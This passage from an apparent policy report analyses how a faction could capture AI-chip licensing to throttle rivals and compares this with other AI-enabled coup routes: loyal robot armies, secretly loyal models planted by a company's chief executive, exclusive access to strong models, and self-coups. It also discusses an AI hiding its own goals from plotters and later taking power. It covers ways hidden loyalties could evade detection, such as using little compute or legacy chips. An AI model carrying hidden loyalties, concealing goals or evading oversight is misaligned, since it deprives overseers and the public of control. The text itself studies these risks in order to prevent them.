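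Cutting the power to a working data centre would be much harsher, and it would stop old chips as well as new ones. A 2025 Texas law sets rules on when sites that use 75 megawatts or more must use less power, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. At the B300's power use per H100e, 75 megawatts can run about 67,000 H100e, so the law covers the sites that matter for frontier AI but not a newspaper's servers. The regulator will probably ask the legislature in January 2027 for more authority over data centres.

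Federal officials have less control over electricity. Most of the Texas grid lies outside the federal regulator's jurisdiction, and the Energy Secretary's emergency powers are meant to keep electricity flowing. A faction in Washington would usually need a governor's help, which a hostile governor could refuse.

### How chip licences compare

The table compares these powers with operating licences that renew every one to three months.

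| Power | Speed | Precision | Secrecy | Who must cooperate | Reach abroad | If the faction loses office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | 1 to 3 months | One owner or site | Motive easy to hide | Holders of the signing keys | All governed chips | Could last if the faction keeps the keys |
| Pressure on cloud companies | Days | One customer | High | Executives and engineers at one to three companies | American-owned sites | Ends |
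| Production order | Days or weeks | One company | Low | The company's own engineers | Mostly domestic | Successor can cancel it |
| Sanctions | Same day | One company | None | Banks and suppliers | Broad | Successor can lift them |
| Procurement ban | Same day | One company | None | Agencies and contractors | Contractors everywhere | Successor can lift it |
| Export order | Hours | One model, but all its users | Low | The company itself | Worldwide | Successor can lift it |
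| Grid pause | Immediate, for new sites | Every project in the queue | Low, though favouritism can hide in it | Regulator and grid operator | None | Construction delays remain |

Licences are slower than some of these powers. They are also less precise than pressure on the cloud company when the target rents its chips. But the largest developers rent whole sites, so a licence could target them almost as precisely.

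The clearest advantage of licences is that few people have to take part. Pressing the owners of the chips involves executives, lawyers and engineers at several companies, any of whom could stall or call a reporter. A handful of officials can let a licence lapse by doing nothing when its renewal comes due. Licences also work against companies that own their chips, such as xAI and Meta, where the faction has no outside owner to press.

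A rough calculation shows how much licences would add to the faction's power over a company that rents its compute. Suppose a developer of OpenAI's size, with 1.7 million H100e, can rent 10% of its normal compute abroad. If the five big cloud companies drop it, it has to rent from owners outside the big five and China, who held just under 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. If a tenth of that is available, the developer gets about 24% of its normal compute from them, which brings its total to 34% with the 10% it rents abroad.

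If licences have applied to all new chips for two years, only 16% of the independent owners' chips are ungoverned. Those owners can then offer about 4% of what the developer needs, and the developer keeps 14% in total. If the cloud companies refuse to drop the developer, it still has their legacy chips and keeps 26%, as in the original case. The leads in months assume the same rate of progress as before.

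| | Cloud companies refuse to help the faction | Cloud companies help the faction |
|---|---|---|
| No chip rules | No lead | 3.0 to 1, or 5 months |
| Licences for two years | 3.8 to 1, or 6 months | 7.3 to 1, or 9 months |

The share of chips available to rent is a guess, and the calculation assumes that all the fleets grow at the same rate. But licences alone would achieve about as much as the cloud companies' help alone. A faction that could already count on Amazon, Google and Microsoft would extend its lead by perhaps four months with chip rules, while a faction that those companies resisted would go from no lead to a six-month lead.

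Licences would probably also make the cloud companies less likely to resist. Amazon might defy a threat to its federal contracts, but if its own chips needed official approval every month, officials could threaten its whole AI business.

### Chips abroad, and a faction out of office

Washington can already put pressure on American-owned data centres abroad, but it can't disable chips that foreigners own. Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the ability to track and disable chips would transfer enormous power to the United States. He compares it with the F-35 fighter, which has no kill switch but depends on American maintenance, software updates and data. A domestic rival that had moved to a foreign-owned site would be exposed to that power in the same way as the site's owner.

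Chip rules differ most clearly from the faction's other tools in the risk they pose after it has lost power. A new president can withdraw a ban, a sanction or an export order on the first day. But if the faction had changed the chips' conditions for accepting updates, as some designs would allow, its successors might not be able to sign licence renewals. Each chip would then stop working when its licence ran out, and the defeated faction could demand something in return for its keys.

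If every AI chip in the country were governed, replacing them would cost about twice the earlier estimate for half of them and take more than a year of the world's chip production at the 2026 rate, although owners might find a way to break the protection sooner. A scheme could avoid most of this danger by letting chips run normally, or at a generous baseline, when nobody signs their licences. That would make the licences less effective against smugglers, so governments focused on China might reject it.

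### Would several approvers be safer than the president?

Defenders of chip rules can reply that these cases make existing powers look worse than chip rules. One official removed two models from the market by letter, without giving public reasons, and one secretary barred a company from defence work by issuing a finding. If a chip accepted a restriction only after a regulator, a court and a legislative committee had all signed it, no single official could do anything comparable.

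Cryptography also has the advantage of being harder to waive than ordinary procedure. The Washington court could excuse the Pentagon for skipping a mandatory step, but a chip that needs three signatures won't accept only two, however urgent a judge finds the case. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. Chip rules could, in principle, build part of such a process into the hardware.

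That holds only if a restriction needs all the signatures, a renewal needs just one, and the faction can't hide a way around the signatures in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie warn that deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism could let one bloc of countries restrict another's chips. A faction inside a chipmaker could plant the same kind of flaw at home.

To catch tampering in the factory, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample, perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If n chips have a flaw that the tests can recognise, and testers sample a fraction p of all chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At one in a thousand, that is 63% for 1,000 tampered chips and practically 100% for the 100,000 that a rival might own. A flaw in the design itself would be in every chip and might pass every test, so they want outsiders to review the reasons for each design choice.

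The reply is weak mainly because well-designed chip rules would not take away any of the existing powers. A faction that could not get three signatures could still send an export order or call Amazon. Chip rules would protect a rival only if the same law made them the sole legal way to restrict the rival's computing, and Congress has shown no sign of giving up its other controls on AI companies in return for such rules.

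Governments also tend to want exceptions in an emergency. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the Washington court accepted the Pentagon's haste partly because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Lawmakers who feared a smuggled cluster or a runaway model would probably want to let one official act alone for a few weeks. A three-signature scheme with that exception would give a new power to the same people who signed the orders of 2026.

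## How does this compare with other ways to seize power using AI?

Chip licences, sanctions and export orders help a faction by weakening its rivals. A faction could also use AI to strengthen itself, for example by replacing soldiers who might refuse its orders. The most detailed account of that danger is an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

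Their argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and can control robots. AI was far from that level when they wrote, but they noted that many researchers and company leaders thought it could plausibly get there within five or ten years. The danger exists even if the AI is not reliably obedient, because plotters might mistakenly trust an AI that was hiding its own goals. Their coup might then succeed, and the AI might later take power from them.

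### AI staff who answer to one leader

Even dictators need other people to fight, govern and keep the economy running, and those people can refuse. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military regime in Ghana that had to hand back power because so many parts of society were unhappy with it. If AI systems could do the work of the people who stop cooperating, a regime like that could survive.

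A leader might get a loyal AI workforce openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In another, a popular president demands that AI systems throughout the government put his instructions first, and the courts let him. Davidson thinks current American law might allow robot soldiers that simply follow the commander-in-chief.

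The leader would not need the whole army. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over expectations. Officers want to be on the winning side, so plotters take over radio stations and announce that the army already supports them. Davidson thinks 10% of an army's AI systems would be enough if they were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

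Forethought therefore recommends that no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Orders to large groups of weapons could require approval from several officials and be subject to a court's veto. Armies could also buy from several suppliers that use different AI developers' systems. More tentatively, Davidson and his colleagues suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens.

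They also want each autonomous weapon to have a remote off-switch that works whatever its AI has learned. This is close to an operating licence, and a plotter could misuse it in the same way. In Davidson's example, a plotter who held the off-switch could disable the other 90% of the army's systems instead of hoping they stayed out of the fight. Splitting control of the switch among several officers would make this harder, but it would slow the officers down when they needed to stop the disloyal 10%.

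Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, worried that AI trained to follow the law could make countries too stable. The American colonies broke British law when they declared independence, and laws are often unclear. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. But an automated army will have to support somebody in a constitutional crisis, so its designers can't avoid the question of whom. He suggested training the AI to predict what Supreme Court judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. If the AI simply obeyed the court whatever it decided, the judges could stage a coup themselves.

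### Loyalties hidden inside a model

The head of an AI company has no legal right to command an army, so he would have to hide the loyalty of the army's AI systems to him. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive replaces his researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, until it reaches the systems the army buys. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until a particular trigger appears. But this kind of deception was still basic and easy to detect in 2025.

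Davidson sees several obstacles to this plan. Somebody might keep a copy of the model and expose the loyalty years later with a new test, or an employee might find the training data. The army would also run its drones with hundreds of specialised systems from different contractors rather than one chatbot, so the company would need hidden control over enough of them. A president can work towards the same goal openly and claim legal authority at each step, so he does not face the same risk of discovery. But the company already has the strongest models, while a president would have to get them from somebody else.

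Filan also objected that an executive who made his AI secretly loyal to him would have proof that an AI can hide its goals, and might wonder whether it was hiding some from him too. Even if he were 95% sure that it wasn't, he might not want to risk his comfortable life by taking a one-in-20 chance of handing the country to the AI. Davidson replied that a company that had already decided to release the model would have accepted most of that risk. But he conceded that a plotter would need to get his AI into the army faster than his competitors did, and that a company worried about losing control of its AI would hesitate to do so. The objection is therefore reassuring only if companies are already cautious.

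Forethought suggests making hidden loyalties harder to plant by splitting a model's development between separate teams and requiring several people to review all the code. The company could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places, so that anyone could later check whether the weights had changed. Outside auditors would need the training data and, ideally, the training code, because a company could train a model to pass their tests. Davidson also likes the idea of having a second company build its own model separately, so that each model could audit the other. One company's system could control a robot while the other's could shut it down.

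Chip rules could weaken that check. If a faction throttled every competitor of the company it controlled, there might be no other company skilled enough to inspect that company's models. The main problem would probably be that the competitors' best researchers might have left for a company with more chips. The shortage of chips itself would probably matter less, because testing a model takes much less compute than training one.

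### Keeping the strongest systems for a few people

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as training runs become more expensive, and cites an estimate that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first company whose AI can do most AI research might quickly get far ahead of the others. A government might also merge the companies into one national project for security reasons.

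Access could narrow inside each company too. Developers are unlikely to release their most dangerous systems to the public, or even to most employees, but a chief executive or head of state could demand access anyway. If AI systems had replaced the researchers, hardly anyone else would need the best models.

With such a lead, the group might hack into the army's autonomous weapons or secretly build its own. Forethought thinks a single project's AI systems could eventually contribute more to military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A head of state might prefer to use the AI to find legal loopholes, write persuasive messages for each group of voters, and help prosecute opponents selectively.

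Capturing the chip rules would mainly help a faction get and keep this kind of exclusive access. Forethought notes, in a single sentence on the idea, that a project with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors, or sabotaging them. Letting a rival's operating licences lapse would be a legal restriction with a similar effect to sabotage.

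Throttling could help a faction even if everyone could use the same model. Many AI systems do better on hard problems when they have more compute to think for longer or try several approaches. Forethought therefore warns that a few people could be the only ones with access to the best abilities because others lacked the compute to run a widely available model at full strength. A faction with the 3.8-to-1 lead from the earlier example could give each copy of the model more time to think.

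A national project would give a faction a much larger advantage than control over chip rules. Forethought thinks centralisation could produce a lead of many years, compared with about six months from throttling in the earlier example. A faction that could merge the companies would have little need to cut off their chips, although the threat of doing so might persuade the companies to join. Davidson thinks a carefully designed national project could make coups less likely than they are today, because AI companies currently face so few checks. He still prefers several competing, regulated projects.

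To prevent exclusive access, Forethought wants AI that is good at strategy to be public wherever possible. Developers should give strong hacking abilities first to the people who protect critical systems. If an ability is too dangerous to release publicly, they should still share it with auditors, legislators from all the main parties and perhaps trusted foreign governments.

In April 2026 Anthropic did something close to this. It judged Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws largely by itself, too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. The partners included Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

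Exclusive access to a strong model can arise without a plot or control over chips. With Mythos, a single company had an unusually strong model, and its managers chose who could use it. They appear to have chosen responsibly, but no law specified which organisations should be protected first. Other developers would probably catch up, but a faction that could stop their chips could make such an advantage last longer.

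### Self-coups without advanced AI

An elected leader can also take power without AI. In a self-coup, a sitting leader illegally attacks the institutions that limit his power, such as the courts, the legislature or elections. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who compile the Colpus dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times that democratically elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945. More than four in five succeeded.

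Ordinary coups, in which somebody else removes the leader, succeeded only 54% of the time between 1945 and early 2026. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successes and 408 failures in that period. A leader attempting a self-coup already commands the government. The success rate of self-coups may also look high because leaders who expect to fail don't try.

Self-coups are becoming more common. A third of the 46 attempts took place in the decade before December 2024. Over half of them targeted the courts or the legislature, and about 40% aimed to undermine elections or keep the winners out of office. Only a quarter involved a declaration of emergency, and about one leader in five suspended or annulled the constitution.

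The number of self-coups depends on the definition. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, found large discrepancies between existing datasets, then counted 147 self-coups by national leaders of all kinds between 1950 and 2022. Chin and Wright count Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 election as an attempted self-coup, but say that self-coups typically don't happen in long-established democracies.

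South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol was one of those who failed. He declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within hours, all 190 members present, including 18 from his own party, voted to end it. Police detained him in January, and in April the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld his impeachment. A special counsel later concluded that he had wanted to eliminate the opposition and monopolise power (Won 2025, *Testing Democratic Resilience*).

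Scholars agree that a self-coup needs at least the tacit support of the security forces, according to GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg. Chin and Wright find that most failures happen when military and party leaders turn against the president. Yoon had some soldiers on his side but seems not to have arranged support among his own party's leaders.

Control over AI chips would not have saved South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, whose martial law lasted about six hours in December 2024. If every chip in the country had needed a new licence each month, with expiry dates spread evenly, refusing all renewals would have stopped less than 1% of them in that time. Chip rules would be more useful to a leader who dismantled the checks on his office slowly, because he could use licence renewals to put pressure on AI and cloud companies for years before he openly broke the law. Some leaders seize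 power in stages. *Incumbent takeovers*, which combines 11 datasets with original research, records 495 power grabs by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019, an average of nearly two each.

### How likely an AI-enabled coup is

Forethought's report calls the risk of people using AI to seize power "alarmingly high" but does not estimate its probability. Davidson gave Filan a rough estimate of 10% for the United States, which he called "very made up". He considers such a seizure about as likely as an AI taking power for itself.

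Davidson thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superhuman AI and that their leaders will use it to gain more influence. He is less sure that an executive would plant a secret loyalty in the AI, or that the loyalty would spread to the armed forces. If each of those two steps had a 40% chance, the company route would have a 16% chance. He also wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a president could attempt a coup too. If the president's route were equally likely and independent of the company's, the combined chance would be 29%. These numbers depend heavily on guesses that nobody can test yet.

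Davidson gave his estimate in 2025, before Mythos. The new model is mostly evidence for a claim he already considered likely, that a few companies would have much stronger AI than everyone else. It offers little evidence about whether an executive would attempt a coup or could control an army through hidden loyalties. Forethought's hacking scenario also depends on armies having already deployed autonomous weapons widely. Mythos does make it easier to imagine a small group disrupting a country's computer systems at a critical moment.

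For a rough comparison, about 15 of the 46 recorded self-coup attempts, or a third, came in one decade. If there are about 100 democracies, each had about a 1.5% chance per year of an attempt and a 1.2% chance of a successful one. Over ten years, the chance of a successful one is about 11%. Davidson's guess of 10% is almost the same, although he gave no time limit. Long-established democracies have had far fewer self-coups than others, so his guess implies that AI could remove most of the protection that the United States has had.

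### Comparing the routes

The table compares chip capture with the other routes. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

| Route | What the plotters must control | Who else must go along | How visible it is | How reversible it is | How far ungoverned hardware blunts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI staff loyal to one leader | Government and military purchases of AI | Many officials and suppliers at first, few people later | High while the systems are being installed | Hard to reverse once the armed forces depend on AI | Very little |
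| Hidden loyalties | The training of a model that the state will use | A few insiders, or nobody if AI does the research | Very low | Easy if found early, very hard if the army already uses the model | Very little, though rivals could use it to inspect models |
| Exclusive access | The best models and the people who grant access | A few executives or officials | Low | The lead shrinks if competitors catch up | Partly, since rivals can still develop and run other models |
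| Chip capture | The signing keys and the process for changing rules | A few officials, and the police or courts if rivals resist | High for a sudden cut-off, lower for slow approvals | Chips restart with new licences, unless the faction keeps the keys | A great deal at first, less each year |
| Self-coup without AI | The leader's office | Security forces and party leaders, at least tacitly | Very high | Often possible in the first hours, difficult later | Not at all |

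Older chips and foreign data centres would protect rivals from chip capture far better than from any of the other routes. Rivals' access to older chips would not make a loyal robot army less dangerous, for example. Chip capture would also give the faction neither soldiers nor a strong AI model, so the faction would need to combine it with another route.

A president could combine control over the chip rules with a self-coup. If he postponed an election, he could threaten to stop the chips of any cloud company that continued to serve the opposition. The companies might obey because they expected him to win, much as officers do in Singh's account. But the threat would work only if the companies also believed the police and army supported him.

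### Disagreement over how much power chip control confers

Kellerman, who argued that remotely disabling chips would transfer enormous power to the United States, draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory of "weaponized interdependence". Some economic networks depend on a few hubs, and a state that controls a hub can spy on other users or cut them off. In 2020, for example, the American government forced chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea to choose between selling to Huawei and keeping access to American software and equipment. An authority that signed licences for most of the world's AI chips would control a similar hub.

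He is writing about power over other countries, but the argument also applies at home. He expects the power to fade if China develops good alternatives to American chips. A domestic AI company would be much less likely to develop its own before its licences expired. On the other hand, voters at home could remove the politicians in charge of the hub, which a foreign government cannot do, and the company could ask a court to overrule them.

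Forethought's priorities suggest instead that control of the AI models and the armed forces matters much more than control of the chips. Davidson and his colleagues spend most of their report on who writes a model's instructions, who can remove its safeguards and whose orders military systems follow. A leader with a loyal automated army could take power even if every rival had plenty of compute. Without one, he would need somebody else to enforce his orders, even if he had more compute than his rivals.

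Supporters of Kellerman's position can reply that control over the chips also affects who controls the models. A company that needed a licence every month would find it hard to refuse a government that wanted an unrestricted version of its best model. Forethought relies on companies to put protective terms into their government contracts, but a company that depended on that government for its licences would have little bargaining power.

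This makes chip control more important as a source of pressure on AI companies than as a way to get ahead of them. Models and armies still seem to matter more at the moment a faction takes power, since a six-month lead in compute would not replace the soldiers, officials or party leaders who could stop the faction. Chip control would matter more in the years before, when the faction was trying to bring the companies under its influence.

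### Could chip verification make a coup harder?

Some features of governed chips might protect a country from the other routes. Davidson told Filan that monitoring large uses of compute would help to catch plotters and AI systems that had escaped human control. A company preparing a coup might secretly train a powerful model. If its chips had to prove the size of every large training run, the model would be much harder to hide from the government, the company's competitors or its own board.

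Under the verification-only approach described earlier, a legislature worried about coups could require these proofs from AI companies without giving anyone an off-switch.

The requirement would also not need to cover every chip in the world. Aarne and Petrie point out that stockpiles of ungoverned chips matter mainly for enforcing global limits on AI development. They matter less if the aim is only to check what a known company does in its known data centres. The company might still use older chips in secret, so inspectors would need a register of those too.

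Adding a hidden loyalty to a model might take little compute, so it would be harder to detect than training a secret model. Suppose it took 10^23 operations, an invented figure equal to 0.02% of the compute behind Grok 4. At the speed assumed earlier, 370 H100s could do this in about nine days. The extra operations could easily fit under a declared limit on the model's total training compute. A company could also do the work on legacy chips, which would leave no signed receipt.

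Receipts could still help if the army accepted only models with an unbroken chain of them from the start of training to the finished weights. A company that changed a model on legacy chips could not then supply the last receipt. The army could also compare the weights with the fingerprint the auditors had recorded. Neither check would show whether the declared training itself had given the model a secret loyalty, so auditors would still need to examine the data and code.

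Aarne and Petrie also discuss guarantees to preserve a balance of power between states, and a similar rule might limit concentration of power at home. For example, it could stop any one developer from using more than 30% of the compute available to the five largest AI labs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of that compute and Google DeepMind about 26%, so the rule would not have affected either. If they had merged, they would have had about 54%, and the rule would have forced them to give some up.

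But a balance-of-power rule would need to limit what chips can do, so there would again be a danger of a faction capturing it. A faction that could change the limit to 27% would restrict only OpenAI. The rule might protect against concentration if several independent institutions had to agree to any change, but so would an ordinary merger law that those institutions were willing to enforce.

Everyone would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each buyer a random selection of finished devices, so that a saboteur could not send a flawed batch to a particular company. They also consider fitting each device with two security processors, from blocs that distrust each other, and locking the device if their outputs did not match. Within one country, a government and its opposition might each choose a supplier. But either side could then stop a device by making its own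 processor give a different output, so this design would protect the reliability of the proofs better than a rival's access to compute.

The other difficulty is who would check the faction. In the international version of the scheme, Aarne and Petrie expect each country's intelligence agencies to look for the others' violations. At home, the intelligence agencies answer to the head of state, who might be leading the plot. Companies would send their proofs to the government, while the government's own data centres remained secret. Exposing a coup led by the head of state would require the chips in military and intelligence data centres to produce proofs too, and the proofs would have to go to people outside the leader's control, such as judges and opposition legislators.
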